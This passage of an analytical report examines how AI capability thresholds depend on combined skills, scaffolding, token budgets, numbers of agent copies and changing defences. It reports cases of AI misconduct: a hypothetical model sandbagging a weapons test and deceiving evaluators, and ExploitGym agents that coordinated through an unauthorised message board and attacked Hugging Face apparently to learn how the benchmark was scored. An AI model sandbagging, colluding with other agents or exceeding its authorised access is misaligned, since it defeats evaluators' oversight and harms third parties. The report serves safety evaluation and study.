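Developers could investigate some of this by experiment. They would have to test systems with uneven skills, because both exam formulas can fit the results of balanced systems about equally well. They could also complete one of the steps for the model. For example, if a model fails a practice attack, testers could give it a working password and let it try again. If it succeeds, getting in was the bottleneck, and its other skills had not made up for that weakness. If it still fails, it must have at least one other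 weakness. By supplying each step in turn, and then several at once, testers could map part of the threshold surface without waiting for a model that can do every step itself.

This works only for the pathways that testers know about. An experiment can show that a model was able to replace one skill with another, but failing to find a replacement doesn't prove that none exists.

### Passing every test and still being dangerous

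Company frameworks usually test each domain, such as biology, hacking or autonomy, against its own limit. On the graph, two such limits form the top and right-hand sides of a rectangle, and a system inside it passes. The rectangle matches the threshold surface only when the harm requires just one of the two skills, and it can be either. Otherwise, a system can pass every test and still be on the dangerous side of the surface.

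Suppose the attack becomes feasible when a system's scores in hacking and persuasion add up to at least 2. A developer sets a limit of 1.5 on each. A system that scores 1.4 in both passes, although its total is 2.8. To rule out every dangerous combination, the developer would have to lower both limits to 1, which would also flag many harmless systems, such as one that scores 1.5 in hacking and 0 in persuasion. If ten skills counted toward the same total, the limit on each would have to be 0.2.

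When an attack requires both skills, testing them separately can fail in another way. Suppose both skills start at 0, where each step succeeds half the time and the whole attack succeeds a quarter of the time. The developer wants to keep the attack's chance of success below 50 percent. As long as persuasion stays at 0, hacking could rise indefinitely without reaching that limit, because half of the attempts would still fail at the persuasion step. The same is true of persuasion while hacking stays at 0. A developer who considers one skill at a time therefore finds no dangerous level of either. But if both rise to 1, as in system B, the attack has a 53 percent chance of success.

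Even when one skill is enough to cause a harm, small chances of success add up across different ways of causing it. A system with ten independent ways to cause a harm, each with a 5 percent chance of success, has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding in at least one.

Raman and colleagues recommend that developers use benchmarks and red teams to evaluate how capabilities interact, as well as individual capabilities and interactions between models. Most of their detailed advice is about models working together. They warn that testing models individually may understate the risk, and cite a finding that a coalition of open-source models did better on various tasks than single models with extra training. They also report that American and British government bodies have recommended studying how general models combine with specialised AI tools. A general model that is weak at designing molecules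 might only need to operate a tool that is good at it.

They say less about how to assess interactions between skills within a single model. They note that OpenAI's framework of December 2023 acknowledged the risk from such interactions but didn't explicitly include them in its weapons thresholds. Their own recommended thresholds don't explicitly include them either, since most are in a table with a separate row for each of eight risk categories. One of their examples, however, involves more than one category. A model recognises that it is taking a test on weapons, deliberately does badly and convinces its evaluators that it is harmless. The developer releases it widely, and it then helps a terrorist. The model's skill at deception makes its weapons score unreliable, so the developer can't tell where the model is on the graph.

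Raman and colleagues acknowledge that interactions make it harder to write a safety case for a general-purpose model. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations, since eight categories give 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, and each category contains many skills. Raman and colleagues repeat Koessler and colleagues' advice to set stricter limits when fewer kinds of harm have been analysed. A developer could also set stricter limits when fewer combinations have been tested.

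A developer could test whole pathways to catastrophe from beginning to end instead of checking each combination of skills, since a full test requires the same mix of skills as the pathway itself. A practice network with simulated employees, for example, would test hacking and persuasion together and let a model substitute one for the other. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so developers have to test the steps separately and make an assumption about how they combine.

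## How far do tools, scaffolding and the number of copies change what a model can do?

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until someone runs it. What it can do then depends on the software around it, the tools it can use, how long it works and how many copies are running. The C in the C-below-T argument could therefore be the capability of the weights, of the weights together with their software, or of a whole deployment with its tools, its users and perhaps thousands of copies. A developer has to choose one of these before comparing C with T, because they can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. For example, a model that fails a hacking test in a plain chat window may pass it with a command line and a week to work.

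### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. They assess systems instead of models. A system includes the model's weights, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, the scaffolding, and any database the model draws on. In their example, a model that can't attack computers might become able to if its standing instructions included the manual for some attack software.

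A system also has affordances, which are the resources and opportunities available to it, such as access to the internet. Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to separate three senses of "capability":

- A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose weights are in storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot can't chat in this sense.
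- Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain for itself. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find a calculator.

New affordances increase a model's contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones. Releasing a model to the public therefore raises C immediately if C is a contextual capability, but not if it is an absolute one. This immediate increase is why Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review any proposal to expand a system's affordances. Contextual capability is too narrow for an inability argument about an AI acting on its own, because the AI might gain new affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) raises the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

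Absolute capability, on the other hand, is too broad to distinguish one model from another unless someone restricts the affordances. "Any hypothetical set of affordances" would include a connection to a better model, and a weak model that can forward questions to a strong one can answer whatever the strong one can.

Scaffolding is hard to classify even within the framework, which treats it as part of the system in one place and as a source of affordances in another. Under the first classification, better scaffolding creates a new system with greater absolute capabilities, whereas under the second, the old system already had those capabilities.

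### What a model could do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define the model much more narrowly, as just the mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They treat prompts, tools and scaffolding as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert is examining vases. Poor lighting may make the expert perform worse, but the expert still has the same expertise.

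On their definition, a model can do X if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". A model is trying to do X when being directed at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require it to have a mind. Testers can check this by changing the input. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't trying to add, because it will still say 57 if the user changes 23 to 24.

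Under this definition, a model can have a general ability that the deployed product lacks, so two apparently contradictory reports can both be true. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries to fulfill them, so it keeps the general ability. If a filter then blocked every harmful answer, the deployed product would lack what Harding and Sharadin call the deployment-specific ability. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software using a model that could not create it alone.

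Because success in "at least one" set of conditions is enough, showing that a model can do something is far easier than showing that it can't. To show that it can't, a developer would have to rule out every set of conditions, and testers only ever try a few.

Harding and Sharadin think that where the model ends is largely a matter of convention. They suggest treating software as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test, and they think especially complex scaffolding may amount to a new model. If they are right, studying the weights can't settle which system a capability belongs to. A developer making a safety argument has to choose, and the sensible choice is whatever system could cause the harm.

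### Gains expressed as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much such additions contribute. Different techniques help with different tasks, so they converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is similar to Anthropic's effective compute. A technique with a gain of 5 raises a benchmark score as much as training with five times the compute would.

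One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain from tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1 percent as much computation as Toolformer's original training.

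| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on some benchmarks | No change |
| An agent that divides work among copies of the model | More than 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one a second model rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

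Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5. Anthropic's 2025 policies required a full new assessment after a fourfold improvement in effective compute, so one good technique could reach that threshold on the tests that suited it.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which tend to come from benchmarks that favor the technique. A very large gain may show only that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. The gain is also meaningless for tasks that no bare model can do, such as browsing the web. They also suspected that combined techniques help less than their separate gains would suggest.

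The models in the study are long out of date, and some of the techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, are now built in through training. But developers should still follow the study's recommendation to treat any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound, because someone may find a better technique later.

### Scaffolding and the price of success

Recent comparisons still find that scaffolding has large effects, though not always on the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone makes a difference of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Epoch's own scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffolding, test environments and token limits, according to its page on *SWE-bench Verified*. The computer running the test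 also matters. Anthropic found that one Claude model, given the same tasks and software, succeeded more often when the machines had computing resources to spare, mainly because fewer runs crashed.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on public results from several kinds of agent test. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that this saving equals roughly two years of ordinary progress in making AI cheaper to run. On one test of general assistants, the same switch helped some models and hurt others. On most of the tests, the ranking of the models depended heavily on the scaffold. The specialised scaffolds may be fitted so closely to their benchmarks that they would do worse elsewhere.

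*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports much smaller effects on success. Vats and Golev ran two models with three freely available scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Token use per solved task varied by up to 40 times, but each model's success rate changed by no more than eight percentage points.

These results are consistent if the choice among competent scaffolds mostly affects how much success costs. A fortyfold difference in cost may not matter much to an attacker with plenty of money, but it could decide whether the attack is possible for one who can afford only a few runs. Scaffolding's contribution to C therefore depends on the attacker's budget.

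Automated scores can also be too high. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the coding agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the models, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer could. So an estimate of the agents' usefulness also depends on whether the system includes a person who comments on drafts.

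### Capability as a curve

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now objects to reporting capability as a single score. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI gave agents token budgets of different sizes and recorded how their performance changed. An agent uses tokens to reason, act and check results, so the budget limits how much work it can do. If the agent's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound on its capability.

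On AISI's hacking tasks, the best recent models had an 80 percent time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. That increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that rate, about 13 months of new models would lengthen the horizon as much as the extra tokens did.

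A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a person would need. No model broke into an AISI practice network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is.

Anyone who can pay for these budgets can use them with little ingenuity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes three deliberately simple methods. The testers allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, between ten and a thousand times the usual amount. When a run became too long for the model to take in, they replaced the earlier part with a summary. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers.

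Extra computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the scores of every model AISI tested levelled off within the model's usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and least where feedback is weak or absent.

The simplest way to use more computing power on a task is to attempt it repeatedly. Small chances of success add up over attempts as they do over separate pathways, so 300 independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But a model's average score doesn't show whether it will benefit from repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, while another always solves one task and never solves the other 99. Both average 1 percent on a single attempt. After 300 attempts at every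 task, the first model will have solved about 95 of them and the second still only one. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is easier with code, which can be tested by running it, than with recipes for a virus.

### Ten thousand copies

Once a model exists, the number of copies is limited only by the computers available to run them. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached it 88 hours after the first agents started, and work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, their combined running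 time would be about a century.

The effort used 2,600 times as many tokens as AISI's token budget of 50 million. Testing one agent at that budget would not have measured what the same weights could do at the larger scale. A related problem, about fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, so the number of copies needed can vary widely even between similar problems.

The success came from the whole deployment, including the people running it, and OpenAI's account does not show how much was due to the number of agents. The company did not report giving one agent the same total budget for comparison. Staff also assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

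A capability threshold can include the number of agents as a variable, alongside skills such as hacking and persuasion. Whether more copies can make up for less skill depends on the task. If every step requires the result of the previous one, 10,000 agents may finish no sooner than one. But agents that can explore separately and share what they learn may succeed at a task that each would fail alone.

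Suppose an agent has to pass through three rooms, each with ten doors. Only one door in each room leads on, and a wrong choice ends that agent's run. An agent that picks at random has a one in a thousand chance of getting through. If 28 such agents try without communicating, the chance that any of them gets through is still below 3 percent. But if they go one at a time and each reports what it found, at most 27 can be lost before the rest know every correct door, so the group is certain to succeed even though no agent has become more skilled.

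Communication here turns a task where one mistake is fatal into one where repeated attempts can succeed. Communication would not help if opening the first wrong door alerted a guard who locked the others.

### When a test of single agents became a group attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how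 the benchmark scored its tasks.

More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. As the attack accelerated, 533 agents were active, and over 90 percent of them soon took part in it. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. Often this was because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent working alone has no one to pass information to, so testing agents in isolation would not show what this strategy can achieve.

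That conclusion is a judgement based on records, since no one has repeated the episode with the agents kept apart. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on error-prone AI tools to read them. Some of the communication was missing. The agents were also far from perfectly organised, as they duplicated work and occasionally came into conflict.

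Even so, the incident undermines the common assumption that testing a single agent shows the upper limit of what a deployment can do. That assumption holds only if the agents stay separate. ExploitGym was meant to measure what one agent could do with its own budget, but hundreds of agents carried out the attack together. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, contact with other agents was an affordance available to the agents, though the testers had not meant to provide it. To assess a deployment of a thousand agents, a developer would also need to test groups, and to report how many agents each group contained and whether they could communicate.

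### The best that anyone can get out of a model

A natural reply to this variation is to define C as the best performance that any feasible method can get from the weights. A poor scaffold or a small budget would then lower the measured score but not C itself. Several of the recommendations above are consistent with this definition. Davidson and colleagues advise testing for dangerous capabilities with the best techniques available, Harding and Sharadin would compare models with each in its own best conditions, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest trying several scaffolds and keeping the highest score when the aim is to find a model's maximum.

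The definition can be written as

$$C(t, b) = \max_{e \,\in\, E(t,\, b)} S(e)$$

Here S(e) is how well the weights perform with an arrangement e of prompts, tools, scaffolding, extra training, running time and copies. E(t, b) is the set of arrangements that people know how to build at date t at a cost of at most b. The maximum of S(e) over this set still depends on the date and the budget, though not on the choice of arrangement.

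The set E grows after a model's release because people invent new techniques and the old ones remain available. C therefore rises or stays level, even though the weights don't change. Step-by-step reasoning was one such discovery, and no one could have predicted it from a measure like perplexity, which doesn't register it. Falling prices can also raise C without any new technique. If tokens became 20 times cheaper, the money that now buys 2.5 million tokens would buy 50 million. On AISI's hacking tasks, that increase in tokens raised the time horizon from 2 hours to 14.

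C would be a fixed number, independent of the date, if it covered every arrangement that anyone will ever build, but nobody could measure it when deciding whether to release the model. This definition would also attribute to the weights the abilities of any future tools they could use, including stronger models. The broadest reading of absolute capability has the same fault.

A larger budget changes little where performance levels off, as on HealthBench. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can also limit its customers' tokens, tools and number of copies, which narrows the set E for them and makes the date and budget matter less. But for a downloadable model, a claim that C is below T applies only to the methods and prices at the time the developer made it. This is why Buhl and colleagues' outline safety case included an allowance for a year of expected gains.

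The right budget depends on who might cause the harm. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A state or a large company could pay that much for an attack, but most lone criminals could not, so the same model might be above the threshold when a state uses it and below it when a lone criminal does. Karnofsky's tripwires allow for this by specifying the user's resources. If the danger is an AI acting on its own inside the company that built it, the relevant budget may be the company's. For example, OpenAI was paying to run the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

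## Does the threshold move with defences and the state of the world?

How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends partly on the defences it faces. If a hospital fixes the software flaw that a hacking tool relies on, the tool stops working there, even though the tool itself hasn't changed. In the comparison with a beam, AI capability is the load and the world is the structure, so T describes the strength of the world. Engineers expect a beam to keep roughly the same strength for decades, but the world's strength against a cyberattack or an engineered virus can rise or fall within months.

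### A key and a changed lock

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property such as fragility, which a glass has even when nobody is hitting it. Fragility seems to be intrinsic, meaning that it doesn't depend on anything outside the glass, so a perfect duplicate of the glass would be fragile too. Jennifer McKitrick's *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) argues that some dispositions do depend on things outside the object. One of her examples, borrowed from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's power to open a certain door, which the key loses when someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Another is a city's vulnerability to bombers, which ends when its people build a system outside the city that shoots down every hostile plane, even though the city itself hasn't changed.

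Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that the key and the city still have their dispositions. The key would open the door if someone put the old lock back, and bombs would destroy the city if the defence system failed. For Park, a thing has a disposition as long as it would interact with something else in the relevant way under a certain condition. The key's disposition comes from its shape and solidity, which the locksmith has not changed.

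Copies of an AI model's weights are nearly perfect duplicates. Suppose one copy is in a country where companies check every order for synthetic DNA, and another is in a country where nobody checks. If only the second copy could help a terrorist make a pandemic virus, the power to cause a pandemic is extrinsic by McKitrick's test. Park would say that both copies have the power, but only one is where someone can use it.

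Park's account is hard to use in a safety argument, because almost any program would cause a disaster under some condition. GPT-2 could start a war if a missile system fired whenever it received an email. A power that every model has can't separate safe models from dangerous ones, and Sharkey and colleagues' notion of "absolute capabilities" has the same problem when it allows any affordance. Still, Park's point about the city matters to anyone who relies on defences, because good defences don't change the model, and the danger returns as soon as they lapse.

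Much of the disagreement goes away once the power is described more carefully. A key's ability to open any lock with a certain arrangement of pins depends only on the key, but whether it opens the front door also depends on the lock. Similarly, a model with its tools and budget may be able to find a certain kind of programming error, but whether it can shut down a hospital also depends on whether the hospital's software contains one. Developers test for the ability to find errors, but T depends on how many errors hospitals have left unfixed.

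T can move with defences and the state of the world and still have a definite value at any given time. But an estimate of T from January is poor evidence about its value in June unless someone has checked how those conditions changed in between.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In the March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most work on AI safety is misdirected. They claimed that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety is meaningless unless it specifies where and how people will use the model.

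Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the criminal never has to show the model the harmful link or file. A developer who wanted to be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it writing emails. They argue similarly that most of what a terrorist would ask about biological weapons concerns general biology, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result.

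They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output, such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites for phishing. They apply this claim mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They still see some use in testing models and training them for safety.

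The phishing argument relies on the model seeing only a small part of the crime, which is less true of agents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025 in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. An agent that performs most of a break-in sees far more evidence of the crime than a chatbot asked for one email. But users can still deceive it. Earlier in 2025, a criminal with limited skills gave a coding agent a false cover story, and the agent then helped to extort 17 organisations in a month.

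The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that May. He argues that AI safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people deploy it. He thinks that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out any of these places don't help.

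The two essays largely address different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where to look to find out whether an AI is safe, while O'Keefe asks where someone can act to make it safer. A carmaker can make a car safer by fitting better brakes, even though nobody could say how safe the car is without knowing about the roads and the driver. They do disagree about how much effort should go into the model, and the right amount probably differs for each harm.

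Looking at the model alone might be enough for an inability argument, in which Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to show that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. If a model is that weak, it doesn't matter which of those settings it ends up in. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since "any realistic setting" is still a context, though a very broad one.

Safety engineers know that such broad claims are hard to support. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it handles frail people, and in a factory, where it mostly endangers maintenance staff. The car industry has a procedure for assessing a part separately from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice because the analyst must consider every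 possible use. For an electric motor, that includes cars with a motor at each wheel, cars with one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, and cars with motors only at the back. Covering all of these is more complex than analysing one actual design. The task would be harder still for a general-purpose AI model, which has far more uses than a motor.

### A different threshold for each actor

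*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates how T depends on who is using the model. Its author, Carter Musheno, calls the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor a gate. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, though a state laboratory has most of them and a novice has very few, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The height of the gate reflects how hard the harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be.

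In symbols, the capability that actor *a* needs from an AI at date *t*, against defences *d*, is roughly

$$T(a, d, t) = H(d, t) - R(a, t)$$

where H is the height of the gate and R is what the actor already has. The subtraction assumes that help from an AI can replace anything the actor lacks, which is often false. Musheno notes that an AI can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or uranium. For someone who has no way of getting them, no amount of advice is enough, and T for a nuclear weapon is in effect infinite.

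In biology, how much a model helps depends heavily on which skills and resources its users lack. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people worked in a laboratory, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a series of tasks. Those models gave novices better plans but not the skill to carry them out. In August 2026, expert researchers used specially trained models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A team like that already has the laboratory and the hands-on skill, so it may lack only a better design tool.

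### An unchanged model in a changing world

Suppose that capability, resources and defences can all be measured on one scale. The harm is an attack that cuts off a region's water, and a downloadable model has a fixed capability of 60 points. In January, an attack needs 100 points to succeed. A novice brings 10 points of skill and resources, a criminal gang 35 and a state agency 110.

In June someone publishes a free hacking program that gives each of them another 10 points. In October the water companies disconnect their oldest pumps from the internet and require physical security keys for logins, which raises the gate to 115.

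| | T for the novice | T for the gang | T for the state agency | Gang's T minus the model's 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90 | 65 | −10 | 5 |
| June | 80 | 55 | −20 | −5 |
| October | 95 | 70 | −5 | 10 |

For the gang, the model is below the threshold in January, above it in June and below it again in October. A safety case written in January, with a margin of 5, would have been false by June even though the developer had not changed the model. In October the margin is twice its January size, again without any action by the developer.

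Someone could also treat the free program as scaffolding. It would then raise the model's capability from 60 to 70 and leave the gang's T at 65, so the gap would again be −5. A new tool can go on either side of the comparison, as long as the developer counts it exactly once. The risk is that nobody counts it, because the people testing the model and the people studying the world each think it belongs on the other group's side.

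Several companies have already written something about defenders or existing tools into their cyber thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues' survey shows.

| Company | What its threshold refers to besides the model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Targets that are "reasonably hardened" |
| Meta | A fully patched corporate network; flaws that the AI can exploit before defenders find and patch them; the price of similar services on the black market |
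| Amazon | Help beyond what other public research or tools offer to a moderately skilled attacker |
| Magic | A tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs; an undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing |

A threshold like Meta's, which depends on whether a model can break into a well-protected network, moves without anyone revising it. If better security practices spread, the standard for a well-protected network rises, and a model that could once break into one might no longer be able to. This keeps the threshold tied to a task that is actually difficult. But a model below the threshold can still be able to break into the many networks whose owners never installed security patches.

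### What British cyber defenders saw in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Criminals were combining cheap open models with automated hacking frameworks originally designed for security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attacks relied on weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. CyberScoop reported that the agency believed good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

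This is good evidence that defences affect T. For an organisation that still uses default passwords, T is low enough for a cheap model to reach, and known measures would raise it. It is weaker evidence of how much those measures would raise T, because the agency could describe only the attacks it saw, and attackers with plenty of easy targets have little reason to try anything harder.

A week later AISI published results from a much harder target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that it had built with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

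The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had automatic protection but no person or AI responding to alarms, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems that should have been harder to reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

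The November and December findings are compatible because the NCSC described what criminals had done with cheap tools, while AISI tested what the best models could do. Together, the findings suggest that the basic measures still protect against most of today's attackers but may not be enough on their own once criminals have models like Astra.

Some of the NCSC's advice makes attacks slower and easier to notice. For example, it recommends planting false passwords or files where no legitimate user would go. An agent that tries to use one wastes some of its budget and sets off an alarm. The alarm is probably the larger benefit. The criminal in Jackson and colleagues' account demanded ransoms of up to $500,000, about 3,000 times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, so even a tenfold increase in costs would not deter such a criminal. An alarm could end the attack if someone responded to it,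 but Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alarms.

### How long defenders have

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who has an AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build one. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying their effects. A bank avoids one kind of fraud by no longer accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, an email scanner defends against another, and a tested backup lets a hospital recover from an attack. All three kinds of measure can raise T. If a catastrophe means 1,000 deaths, an attack may no longer kill enough people to count if the hospital recovers within an hour.

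The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to adapt to a new capability, from when it first appears in the most advanced models to when almost anyone can get it. She thinks governments should use this period to build resilience, because trying to stop the spread for good is unlikely to work.

For cyberattacks, the buffer is short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared slightly older downloadable models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so if the gap stays at six to seven months, anyone will be able to download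 a model of similar hacking ability by about April 2027.

Defenders can put only some defences in place in that time. Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and a company can replace its passwords in a week. But techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* lists a national system of automated cyber defence as a five-year programme. In biology, CSIS reports that the US government was due to update its rules for screening DNA orders in August 2025 and had not finished a year later. That delay is longer than the buffer for cyberattacks, although the buffer in biology may be different.

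A safety argument for a closed model therefore has a second deadline, which is when a free model can do the same things. After that, keeping dangerous users away from the closed model matters less. The developer can't prevent this, but it can warn defenders early about what is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such warnings should be the main purpose of red teaming.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

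Defenders can use AI too. A British government pilot project used AI to search the government's own code and found hundreds of potential flaws, according to techUK. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. So T might rise along with C, and whether it rises as fast depends on how each side benefits from more of the same tools.

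Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws. They found a similar pattern in both, with further investment by both sides favouring the attacker when both have invested little and the defender when both have invested a great deal.

A small example with software shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability p, and the defender, who has equally good tools, independently finds and fixes each one with the same probability. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

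$$U = N\,p\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and U is the expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses. U is 9 when each side independently finds 10 percent of the flaws, and 25 when each finds half. It falls back to 9 when each finds 90 percent, and to about 1 when each finds 99 percent. AI that improves both sides equally therefore makes the program less safe until each finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

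However, an attacker may need only one flaw. When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, there is still a 63 percent chance that the attacker has at least one that works. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. The defender does gain the advantage eventually, but this might happen very late for a target that a single flaw would bring down.

The formula also assumes that a flaw stops being a risk as soon as developers fix it. But the fix has to reach users, and until it does, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Better defences can therefore lower T for a few days before they raise it.

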